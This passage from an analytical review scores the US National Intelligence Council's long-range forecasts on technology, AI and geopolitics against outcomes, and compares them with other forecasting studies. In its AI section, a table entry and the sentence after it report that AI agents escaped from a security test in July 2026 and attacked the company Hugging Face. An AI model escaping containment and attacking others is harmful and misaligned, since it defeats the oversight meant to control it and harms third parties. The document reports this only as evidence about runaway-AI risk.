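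The 2000 edition contains a sound warning about cyberattacks and a false alarm about directed-energy weapons. According to Defense One, the NIC wrote that reliance on computer networks was making American infrastructure a more attractive target, but that it did not know whether cyber warfare would "ever evolve into a decisive combat arm". Both statements were sensible, since by 2015 hackers had broken into Sony Pictures and the US government's personnel files, but no country had won a war through cyber warfare. The NIC also expected adversaries to turn to new technologies such as directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves, against US forces. No adversary had done so by the end of 2014.

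### Artificial intelligence from 1997 to 2017

In its first three editions, the NIC wrote about computers mainly as tools for communication, trade and attack. RAND studied information technology separately from its 2001 survey. In the survey, it imagined more sophisticated robots but did not treat machine intelligence as a trend of its own. Looking back on the 2000 edition, David Gordon told Defense One that merging technological change with geopolitics was "one of the hardest things to do in these reports".

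In 2008 the commissioned study discussed AI as the component that robots still lacked. SRI's analysts thought that "truly intelligent robots" were unlikely by 2025, and that AI was the main barrier. They expected the sensors, motors and power systems to be ready first. Their forecast about robots was correct, since no robot on sale in 2025 could do general housework reliably. But by then AI had advanced further relative to the hardware than they expected. Language models could pass law exams and write software while robots still had trouble folding laundry, so an official who judged AI's progress by robots would have missed most of it.

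In another scenario in the National Intelligence Council study, "Lost Patience", AI advances too late to interest robot makers and spreads through cars and consumer electronics instead. This is closer to what happened, though SRI did not explore it in detail.

The 2012 edition did not include AI among its four areas of technology or among the three developments it stressed in information technology. That autumn, about ten weeks before the NIC published the report, three researchers at the University of Toronto had entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the next best entry. Companies quickly adopted the method, and the deep-learning boom began.

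It would be harsh to blame the NIC for missing a result that few people outside the field had noticed. It had even recognised that organisations were collecting data faster than their systems could use it, a problem that neural networks would help to solve. In the same edition, it warned that robots and 3D printing could make low-skilled and semi-skilled factory workers redundant, but it did not foresee that programs would soon draft legal documents and write code.

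By 2017 the NIC had made AI part of its main argument. It warned that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust, which could displace workers and block the usual way poor countries grow richer. It also thought that autonomous weapons might make governments more willing to start a conflict, because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. The NIC was following an existing debate, since AI had already beaten a champion at the board game Go and many economists were writing about automation.

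### The 2021 chapter

*Global Trends 2040* gives AI its own section in the technology chapter. It distinguishes narrow AI, which solves specific problems, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that might match or exceed a person's capacity to understand and learn. A chart covering 1970 to 2060 shows narrow AI advancing from airplane autopilots and antilock brakes to facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. For AGI, the chart has only a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

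The forecasts in the text are broad. The NIC wrote that by 2040 AI would benefit almost every aspect of life, including health care, transport, education and farming. It would transform almost all industries, eliminating some kinds of jobs and creating others. It would give strong advantages to countries that built it into their armed forces and help authoritarian governments monitor their people.

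Several of the warnings explain how the harm might happen. The NIC wrote that AI systems make decisions in opaque ways, which raises the chance of bias and "unexpected outcomes". It warned that attackers might corrupt a system's data to distort its results, and that wide use of AI in warfare could lead to unintended fighting or escalation. A government could act on these warnings, for example by testing systems before an army uses them.

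The warning about runaway AI is much less detailed. In the last paragraph of the chapter, under the heading "Existential Risks", the National Intelligence Council (NIC) listed runaway AI beside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and called them all "low-probability, high-impact events". It also described them as "anthropomorphic", apparently meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people. The NIC deserves some credit for including AI in such a short list. But it gave the risk only two words and did not say what would make an AI run away, what the early signs might be, or how low the probability was, so a reader who did not already know the argument could not have learned it there.

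The NIC was also unclear about how confident it was. It expressed confidence about technology in its *Foreword*, but it began the chapter by warning that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a useful product is hard to see.

The chapter's largest omission is language models. OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could write fluent text on almost any subject, nine months before the report, and ChatGPT followed 20 months after it. The NIC did mention "improved software for everyday tasks", but that is too vague to count as a forecast of language models.

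The report also put too much weight on data. Under the heading "Data Will Be King", it predicted that whoever could collect and store the most data would have an advantage. It named computing capability as one of the things that made AI possible, but left it out of its list of the core elements of technological supremacy, which were "talent, knowledge, and markets". Governments have since competed hardest over advanced chips, and in October 2022 the United States sharply tightened its limits on selling them to China.

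### AI in late 2026

Five and a half years after the NIC published the chapter, AI systems can do much that it does not describe. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4, a model from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least a 270-fold increase in about three years, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that task length doubled about every four months when models had to succeed 80 percent of the time.

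Mathematics shows a similar jump. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These results do not settle whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming the model was AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI, demandingly defined, in 2050, assuming it comes this century. "Unclear" was therefore a defensible answer in 2021, and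 many specialists would still give it. But the NIC could have published a range of dates with probabilities, which would have helped a President decide whether to plan for AGI within one term or several.

The table separates what the NIC named in the chapter from what it dated and what it sized.

| Named in 2021 | Date | Size or probability | Situation in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benefits almost every aspect of life | By 2040 | None | Widely used in offices, schools and software, less so on farms |
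| AI disrupts the global labour force | None | None | No mass unemployment, but fewer young workers in exposed jobs |
| AI strengthens armed forces | None | "Strong advantages" | Some drones in Ukraine steer themselves to their targets |
| Fake video distorts the truth | None | Larger than disinformation in 2021 | Cheap and common |
| AGI | "Unclear" | None | Experts disagree on when, or whether it is close |
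| Runaway AI | None | "Low-probability" | No catastrophe, but agents have escaped from tests |

The entry on jobs relies on *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers. The last entry refers mainly to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the software company Hugging Face.

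The NIC put a date on only one of the six. A reader in 2021 would have known that AI was important, but could reasonably have assumed they had two decades to prepare. The chapter also did not mention that AI might speed up research on AI itself. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, reported that its systems, under human direction, could do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. If that continues, the next five years of progress may be harder to project from the last five.

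### Hype or underestimation?

In 2008 the NIC admitted that it had often underestimated the impact of technology. The 17 entries below, drawn from summaries, the technology chapters and Defense One's review, only partly support that assessment.

| Field | Source | Claim or omission | Outcome | Grade | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | RAND, 2001 | Life spans grow much faster by 2015, rich countries first | Largest gains in Africa | Wrong | Hype |
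| Health | NIC, 2012 | Human augmentation for those who can pay by about 2030 | A small number of patients, mostly in trials | Right direction, wrong speed so far | Hype |
| Computing | RAND, 2001 | Transistor gates of 20–35 nanometres by 2015 | About 20–25 | Correct | None |
| Computing | NIC, 2000 | US infrastructure a more attractive target for hackers | It was | Correct | None |
| Computing | NIC, 2012 | Partly integrated systems in new cities by 2030 | Common in Asia | Correct so far | None |
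| Computing | NIC, 2021 | 64 billion connected objects by 2025, "by some estimates" | About 21 billion | Right direction, wrong size | Hype |
| Weapons | NIC, 2000 | Adversaries turn to directed-energy weapons against US forces | None had by late 2014 | Wrong | Hype |
| Energy | NIC, 2008 | New energy technologies probably not viable and widespread by 2025 | Solar power and batteries were | Wrong | Underestimation |
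| Energy | NIC, 2012 | Solar energy at the forefront by 2030 | Fast growth | Correct so far | None |
| Energy | NIC, 2012 | Advanced biofuels at the forefront by 2030 | Still marginal | Wrong so far | Hype |
| Robots | SRI, 2008 | No truly intelligent robots by 2025 | None on sale | Correct | None |
| Robots | SRI, 2008 | Much more autonomous military drones by 2025 | In use in Ukraine | Correct | None |
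| Robots | SRI, 2008 | Chinese firms compete in household robots by 2025 | They lead the market | Correct | None |
| AI | NIC, 2021 | Benefits in almost every aspect of life by 2040 | Well under way in 2026 | Correct so far | None |
| AI | NIC, 2021 | Runaway AI is a low-probability event | No probability given | Not checkable | Unknown |
| AI | NIC, 2021 | Emergence of AGI "unclear" | Still disputed | Not checkable | Unknown |
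| AI | NIC, 2021 | Nothing on language models | In mass use from 2022 | Not mentioned | Underestimation |

Eight of the claims are correct or on course. Of the seven errors, five were hype and two were underestimates, though a different selection of claims could easily change that balance. The two underestimates were the most harmful errors for a planner. Cheap solar power and batteries changed which countries sell the world its energy equipment, and language models intensified the competition between the United States and China over advanced chips. Believing the forecast of 64 billion connected objects would have done an official very little harm.

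The errors also differ by field. The NIC and its contractors were too hopeful about treatments and devices that have to work inside the human body, and about fuel from crop waste, which never became cheap. They were too cautious about solar panels and batteries, which became cheaper as factories made more of them, and about AI models, which improved as companies spent more on computing. The NIC was also too hopeful about connected devices, even though factories can make those cheaply too. It repeated a market estimate of 64 billion devices in 2025 without comparing it with its own figure of just over 20 billion in 2020. The number would have had to triple in five years.

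## Why did the reports go wrong where they did?

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) most often went wrong by assuming that recent conditions would last, or that most experts were right about how those conditions would change. These assumptions explain its errors on growth, energy, Korea and Iraq better than anything else does. Its reluctance to analyse American policy explains a few others. The NIC could have avoided several of its worst claims by using information that was public when it wrote, although nobody in 1997 could have given the dates of the September 11 attacks or the 2008 crash.

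A good explanation of the NIC's errors also has to fit its successes, because it is easy to find a bias behind a forecast that is known to have failed. For example, if the errors came from assuming that trends would continue, the NIC should have done well wherever they did and badly wherever they broke.

### Wirtz and George on the 2008 edition

The main academic study of the question, *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 2022), covers a single edition. In it, James Wirtz and Roger George reviewed the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025*. Wirtz teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, and George spent 30 years as a political analyst at the CIA and also served as a national intelligence officer. Most critics of the series ask only about its mistakes. Wirtz and George complained that scholars and practitioners had spent little time on what makes such estimates accurate,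 what causes mistakes, and why the estimates miss some important developments.

They concluded that several analytical biases had shaped the report. They also found that US estimates of the future, and this one in particular, do not adequately consider one critical factor. Neither the biases nor the factor appears in the journal's public summary. A factor missing from every edition could explain why all the editions contain similar mistakes, but not why some did better than others.

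Wirtz and George published three years before the edition's target year, so they could not yet know whether forecasts such as a multipolar world by 2025 would prove right. Studying only one edition also makes it hard to separate the NIC's habits from the unusual circumstances of 2008, when oil reached record prices and large banks were failing.

### Projecting the present

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the series with Philip Tetlock, told The Washington Times that the most common problem was treating current conventional wisdom as a guide to the distant future. He thought the mistake was natural because whatever is happening now is happening for a reason and will probably continue.

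Treverton, who chaired the NIC in 2015, reached a similar verdict when he compared the 2000 edition, which looked ahead to that year, with events. He judged that it had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection. He admitted to the same fault in his own book, a cheerful view of globalisation that he finished before September 2001.

Mathew Burrows, the principal author of three editions, traced the habit to the start of the series in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports* (Burrows, 2021). He wrote that the officials who conceived the series in the mid-1990s thought they only needed to study trends in a world that the United States was sure to lead. A decade later, they had decided that change was the norm, and they made scenarios the core of the report.

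*Aspirations and Anxieties* (Gilbert 2012), a master's thesis on the 2008 edition, concludes that the scenarios had a similar weakness because they are really stories about the present, in particular about free-market globalisation and American supremacy. The NIC developed them using intuitive logics, a method that the oil company Shell had pioneered. Experts identify the main driving forces through discussion and brainstorming, and rely on their own experience instead of fitting curves to historical data. The NIC ran the results through its computer model only in the final stage. Duck of Minerva also suspected that such exercises reveal more about the present than the future. This claim is hard to test, because every forecaster has to start from the ideas of the time.

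Horowitz's explanation is easier to test, but it combines extending a trend with believing what most experts believe, and those two habits had different results.

Extending trends usually worked. When the NIC's numbers differed much from a simple forecast, the simple forecast was nearly always closer. The NIC went wrong by extending trends from the wrong years, as when it based its forecast of world growth on the boom of the late 1990s.

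Following the experts did more harm in politics. The 1997 forecast of a transformed North Korea departed from a straight-line projection, but it agreed with the many analysts who thought the regime might collapse. The NIC's belief that Iraq would continue its nuclear programme was also widely shared. The NIC may also have forecast change because officials have little use for a report that says the next decade will resemble the last.

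China is the best test among the reports' successes. Burrows recalled that many China experts in the mid-2000s did not expect Beijing to abandon Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its strength. The 2004 edition nonetheless warned that China would want to make its own rules and would not fit into a Western-led order the way Japan had. If Burrows remembered correctly, the NIC made one of its best judgements by disagreeing with the specialists. But he also admitted to "grim satisfaction in being proved right", which may have affected his memory, and the same edition expected India to matter about as much as China.

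The NIC went wrong when it adopted a popular view without checking it against a longer record. An unoriginal idea can still be correct. Shay Hershkovitz, an intelligence scholar writing in The Hill, complained that the 2017 edition's central argument, that progress makes the world both richer and more dangerous, was 25 years old, and traced it to the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck. Yet that edition's warning about war between states came true within about five years.

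### Did consultation make the reports too safe?

The NIC built each edition by gathering and combining expert opinions. Burrows (2021), in *How the US does foresight*, called this process "Delphic", after the Delphi method of polling experts, and wrote that the NIC later added foreign experts whose views might clash with those of Americans. For the 2017 edition, Treverton and his colleagues held focus groups with students in Mexico City, entrepreneurs in Bangalore and women's groups in several cities.

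More participants help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose every expert's error is typically the same size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same research. The variance of their average error is then one expert's variance times 0.5 + 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of experts. This multiplier is 0.52 for 25 experts and 0.5002 for 2,500, so a hundred times as many experts would reduce the typical error by only about 2 percent. If their errors were independent, the typical error would fall by 90 percent. The NIC would gain more from a few people with unusual information than from hundreds who agree with each other.

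Consultation didn't necessarily make the reports timid. Three of the four geopolitical claims graded wrong come from the 1997 edition, for which the NIC consulted the fewest outsiders. Later editions contain more errors about the size or speed of a change than outright failures. Wider consultation may have helped, or the NIC may have hedged more. Agreement among experts doesn't always produce a cautious forecast either. The 2002 AIDS assessment involved some of the most respected researchers in the field, and its projection was at least six times too high.

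Other critics blame the institution more than the method. Meyer, in *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, argues that the most useful foresight disrupts existing policies, and that bureaucracies have found imaginative ways to prevent it. *The US Intelligence Community's New Year Wish*, in The Nation, argues more bluntly that people the government pays to protect the present are badly equipped to imagine anything else.

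Burrows's recollections give this some support. He wrote that the European Commission objected in 2004 to the NIC's picture of a faltering Europe, though most of the European experts the NIC had consulted agreed with it. He also said that "multipolarity" and American "relative decline" were taboo until he and his colleagues sneaked them into the 2008 edition. A month before he said this, however, he had written that the series talked openly about relative decline from 2004. The 2004 edition fits that earlier account better, because it forecast a relative loss of American influence. The taboo may have affected the NIC's wording more than its forecasts.

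Review by other agencies is an even weaker explanation. *Global Trends* does not have to represent the agencies' agreed view, so they have less power to soften its claims than those of an ordinary national estimate.

### American choices

American intelligence officers are supposed to analyse the world and leave policy to elected officials. Silberzahn & Jones, a blog on strategic surprise, relays the strategist Thomas Barnett's complaint that the agencies believe they must never advocate policy, and calls this premise naive. The rule protects analysts from political pressure, but it also makes it awkward for them to consider what the US government might do, even in regions where American decisions matter most.

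Even the correct forecast about Saddam Hussein shows this effect. The NIC expected him to be gone by 2010 but did not discuss an American invasion, which is what removed him. The 2000 edition likewise gave no warning of the American war in Afghanistan.

Even so, this explanation covers only some of the errors. Ten of the graded geopolitical claims were either wrong outright or wrong about size or speed. American decisions were a main cause of perhaps three of these errors, on alliances, globalisation and terrorism after 2017. Those decisions had much less to do with Vladimir Putin's recovery of power from the Russian regions or the survival of the North Korean regime.

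The NIC could also write about American choices. In 2004 it considered how North Korean missiles would limit Washington's options, and it imagined a president facing voters tired of policing the world. It wrote about these choices more boldly in fictional scenarios than in its forecasts, perhaps because a scenario does not commit anyone to a view about the current President.

After leaving government, Burrows published a book on the future, which the reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* (2014) described as essentially a presentation of the 2012 report, heavily geared towards influencing American policy. If the rule against advocacy had concealed a very different view of the future, he could have revealed it in the book. This suggests that the rule removed recommendations from the reports but did not greatly change the forecasts.

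The blind spot may extend to America's friends. Meyer notes that friends and partners sometimes surprised analysts more than adversaries did, as when Ukraine proved able and willing to resist the full-scale Russian invasion. In *Global Trends*, the NIC looked for weak banks mainly in emerging markets and for populists mainly in Latin America and Asia, but both also appeared in the United States and Europe.

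### Interactions and slow problems

Reviewers commissioned by the NIC asked it in 2012 to trace how one event leads to another. Burrows thought the 2021 edition still did too little of this. He found its five scenarios an almost mechanical run through the ways Western relations with China might develop. He would have preferred a deeper look at one challenge, such as climate change or another pandemic, or a scenario about whether artificial intelligence (AI) would empower or disempower people.

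Scenario writers have a practical reason for leaving interactions out. Fyffe explains in *Hypothetical futures and the polycrisis* that they usually work with a small number of drivers because adding more can multiply the possible futures until there are too many to be useful. The NIC described four worlds in the 2012 edition, but its six game-changers would have 729 (3⁶) possible combinations if each could turn out in just three ways.

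Some of the Council's best work did follow a chain of consequences. In 2004 it reasoned from North Korean missiles to American caution, and from there to allies' interest in nuclear weapons. But in 1997 it reasoned from the transformation of North Korea to the end of military tension, and then to doubts about the purpose of American forces in the region. North Korea was not transformed, so the later steps failed too. The 2004 chain was safer because its first step was already visible, with North Korea openly working on a bomb.

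Michael Marien, a futures researcher, objected in *Book-Reviews*, a column in the journal *Cadmus*, that the 2012 edition understated the threat of climate change by treating it as a black swan. But the black swan entry in the NIC's table was for much faster warming than expected. The NIC also addressed ordinary warming, forecasting more extreme weather, with wet areas becoming wetter and dry areas drier.

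The other editions do not show a lasting tendency to downgrade the subject. Gilbert lists climate change among the six main drivers of the 2008 edition, and the NIC made the environment one of the four structural forces in the 2021 edition. The NIC also did not consistently play down slow-moving problems, since it overestimated the growth of AIDS and of demand for water.

Marien has a better case against the label "black swan", since the same table included a severe pandemic. At the previous century's rate, the chance of some new pandemic between 2012 and 2030 was about even, though a severe one was less likely. A reader who took the label to mean something very improbable would have been badly misled.

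### Were the misses simply unforeseeable?

The reports' errors may not need any of these biases to explain them. The CIA publication *Limits of Prediction* says that forecasters do not do much better, on average, than chance or simple actuarial models, though this does not mean that most of the intelligence agencies' estimates are wrong. Horowitz told The Washington Times that an analyst looking 20 years ahead in 1900 would have missed the First World War, and one doing so in 1930 would have missed Hitler's rise and the Second World War. On this view, any report that looks so far ahead will contain many errors, and critics will find patterns in them afterwards.

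*Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that reviewers often exaggerated how badly Tetlock's experts had done. Tetlock found that the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation, but he did not find that they were only as accurate as chance. Most of their forecasts covered one to five years, so the results are only indirect evidence about 15-year forecasts.

All eight of the NIC's growth and energy projections that missed were too high. If the misses were just bad luck, with each one independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But the eight projections come from only three editions, and projections within an edition shared assumptions about growth. Counting each edition as one independent error raises the chance to 1 in 8, so bad luck remains a possible explanation.

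A more direct test is to ask what the NIC could have known. The table applies this test to eight errors and omissions from different fields.

| Error or omission | Evidence available at the time | Could the NIC have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1997: no movement will threaten US interests globally | Osama bin Laden had publicly declared war in August 1996 | Yes, by being less certain |
| 1997: North Korea transformed within 15 years | The regime had already survived its founder's death | Partly |
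| 1997: no mention of the 2008 crisis | Financial crises recur, but nothing pointed to that year | The possibility, but not the date |
| 2000: world growth of about 5 percent | The 1990s average was just under 3 percent | Yes |
| 2002: 20–25 million people with HIV in India by 2010 | The survey that corrected the starting figure came years later | Only in part |
| 2012: AI missing from the main technologies | The Toronto image-recognition result was about ten weeks old | Probably not |
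| 2021: 64 billion connected devices by 2025 | The NIC's own figure for 2020 was just over 20 billion | Yes |
| 2021: nothing on language models | GPT-3 was nine months old | Yes |

Hindsight makes these clues look more obvious than they were, especially bin Laden's declaration, which was one of many threats analysts had to consider. The limits of prediction explain why the NIC missed particular events, but it did not need to predict September 11 to avoid claiming so confidently that no hostile movement would emerge.

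Treverton found a simple remedy for overconfidence. At the end of his own book, he asked what could upset its optimistic view of the future, and named a major terrorist attack on the United States and a global recession. Both happened within a decade, though this was no great feat of prediction, since he gave no dates and a recession was sure to come eventually. He later wished that the 2021 edition had asked similar questions, such as what would follow if the United States broke apart, China took Taiwan fairly peacefully, or someone used a nuclear weapon in South Asia. Drafting such a list in 1997 would have made it harder to write that no movement could threaten American interests around the world, even though a President could not have used it to tell which shock to expect.

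## Do other long-range forecasts do better?

Forecasts that look a few months ahead can be much more accurate than *Global Trends*, but those that look 15 years or more ahead are not clearly better. Researchers have scored so few of these long-range forecasts that the comparison is rough. Specialists have done well on some narrow questions, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and no better than educated outsiders on others. Compared with other long-range forecasts, the National Intelligence Council's (NIC) record is fairly ordinary.

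### Political forecasts of up to five years

The 284 experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) had trouble beating simple extrapolation even over one to five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts struggled to forecast their own field better than experts from other fields did.

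Canadian intelligence analysts did far better over a shorter horizon. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one Canadian unit made between 2005 and 2011, looking up to about a year ahead. The unit attached numerical probabilities to most of its forecasts, which few intelligence bodies do. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of the events.

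Some of the questions were probably easy. In one forecast, the analysts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and the answer to such a question is nearly always no. But the analysts also did well on the forecasts Mandel and Barnes classed as harder. Their main fault was underconfidence, since they told likely events from unlikely ones better than their cautious probabilities implied.

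Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found the same accuracy and underconfidence over about a decade of Canadian intelligence forecasts, whether or not the analysts used numbers. But accuracy dropped substantially when readers relied on their own interpretation of the verbal probability terms, as the NIC's readers had to do with most of its forecasts.

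Some evidence suggests that American estimates can be sound too. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman examined ten products, including the key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates. Events forecast in more confident language happened more often.

The officials who use such estimates are much less reliable judges of uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than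 the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to everything. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future.

Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever possibility they are asked about. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. He suggests that this bias may lead analysts to overestimate the chance of change. The NIC overestimated that chance when it forecast the transformation of North Korea.

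These were quick survey answers, so they show officials' intuitions rather than what a team can produce over months. The overconfidence was also fairly easy to reduce. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few experts much longer-range questions. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

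On nuclear weapons, specialists beat two baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. One baseline assumed no change, and the other used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Across all horizons, the specialists' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. The specialists also raised false alarms less often. When they gave a country a better-than-even chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists.

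Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, and both did better than the frequency baseline. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same results, notes that even the easiest border forecasts, at five years, separated events from non-events less well than the specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts.

The NIC's record has a similar pattern. One of its best forecasts, made in 2004, was about North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and one of its least helpful was about Moscow's control over its neighbours. But two cases are weak evidence, and the NIC was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme.

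The study is encouraging but small. Only 4 of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 of those in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they don't claim that anyone could forecast most of world politics 25 years ahead.

The average forecast of a large enough group beat the typical individual's, and the gain was greatest at 25 years, the longest horizon. The NIC already consulted widely for each edition, so it could have collected probabilities with little extra effort.

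The same forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists put it at 11 percent on average for the first 25 years, and generalists put it at 18 percent. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. A good record on ordinary events is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about rare catastrophes.

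Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such risks because it penalizes false reassurance more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 10 percent chance and another gave it 1 percent. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98. Their logarithmic scores, the negative natural logarithms of the stated probabilities, are 2.3 and 4.6, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large.

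### Technology

The best result for long-range technology forecasts comes from the US Army. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts, mostly for 2020, from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated from 0 to 1 how far each forecast had come true, and the average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

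Kott and Perconti made it easier in some ways for forecasts to score well. They left out vague forecasts, which the NIC often made. They also counted a technology as available if a working system had passed its tests in any technologically developed country, even if no army had bought it. They used no baseline and did not count technologies that the forecasters had missed, though they consider such omissions just as serious as false predictions.

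A stricter test gives a much worse result. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and others, in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. To count as a success, a forecast had to get the event's date right to within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, which is 4.5 years either way for a 15-year forecast. The NIC's 2000 forecast about North Korea's intercontinental missile was two years early, so it passes Fye's test but fails Kott and Perconti's, which requires the technology to exist by the target year.

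Commercial success is even harder to predict. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were also more accurate on information technology. Richard Albright found that about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He thought forecasters had benefited from steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967. Such trends would also explain why RAND forecast the size of transistors so well in its study for the NIC. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades by 2008, so the NIC could have used the same kind of trend to avoid one of its worst technology errors.

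### Artificial intelligence

Forecasters have made errors in both directions about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk for 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Participants also answered questions about nearer events, and in 2025 the institute scored their answers to the questions whose outcomes were known by then.

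Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The forecasters overestimated progress on some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with renewable power.

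*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake by overestimating the pace of AI progress. It described AI systems surpassing humans at nearly everything by the end of 2027. When its writers graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had described. At that rate, the 32 months between publication and the end of 2027 would stretch to about 49, delaying the scenario's outcome until 2029. This was a self-assessment covering only one year, but the error was much smaller than that of forecasters who had thought Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely.

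The institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which nobody can check soon. The panel's forecasts for the next few years will show earlier whether experts still underestimate the pace of AI progress.

### How the NIC compares

The table compares the main studies with the NIC's record. For the studies that used Brier scores, the result column shows how much lower the forecasters' average score was than the baseline's. In the two NIC rows, a forecast that got the direction right but the size or speed wrong earns half a point, much as on Kott and Perconti's scale. Those rows exclude omissions and uncheckable claims.

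| Forecasters | Number scored | Horizon | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political experts | About 28,000 | Mostly 1–5 years | Usual frequency of such events | Had trouble beating it |
| Canadian analysts (Mandel and Barnes) | 1,514 | Up to about 1 year | Overall frequency | 69% lower |
| Security officials (Friedman) | 63,130 | Mostly present facts | Always 50% | 12% higher |
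| Nuclear specialists (Tetlock and colleagues) | At least 858 | 5–25 years | Overall frequency | 56% lower |
| Border specialists (same study) | At least 1,140 | 5–25 years | Overall frequency | 24% lower |
| Writers on military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 81 | 20–30 years | None | 0.76 out of 1 |
| NIC and contractors on technology | 14 | 4–19 years | None | 0.64 out of 1 |
| NIC on geopolitics | 15 | 5–17 years | None | 0.53 out of 1 |

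The NIC scored almost the same on technology as the military writers did on weapons, armour and vehicles. Its geopolitical score is lower, but reviewers picked most of those claims with hindsight. Neither score shows that the NIC did worse than others would have done on the same questions.

A better comparison would be the closest foreign counterpart, the British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, which looks about 30 years ahead. No edition has reached its target year yet, and there seems to be no published review that scores its forecasts so far. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a separate British government effort at scored forecasting, an online tournament in which civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics anonymously forecast geopolitical events. One purpose of the tournament is to improve long-range forecasts on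 subjects that the latest crisis has pushed aside.

### Why US agencies did not adopt scored forecasting

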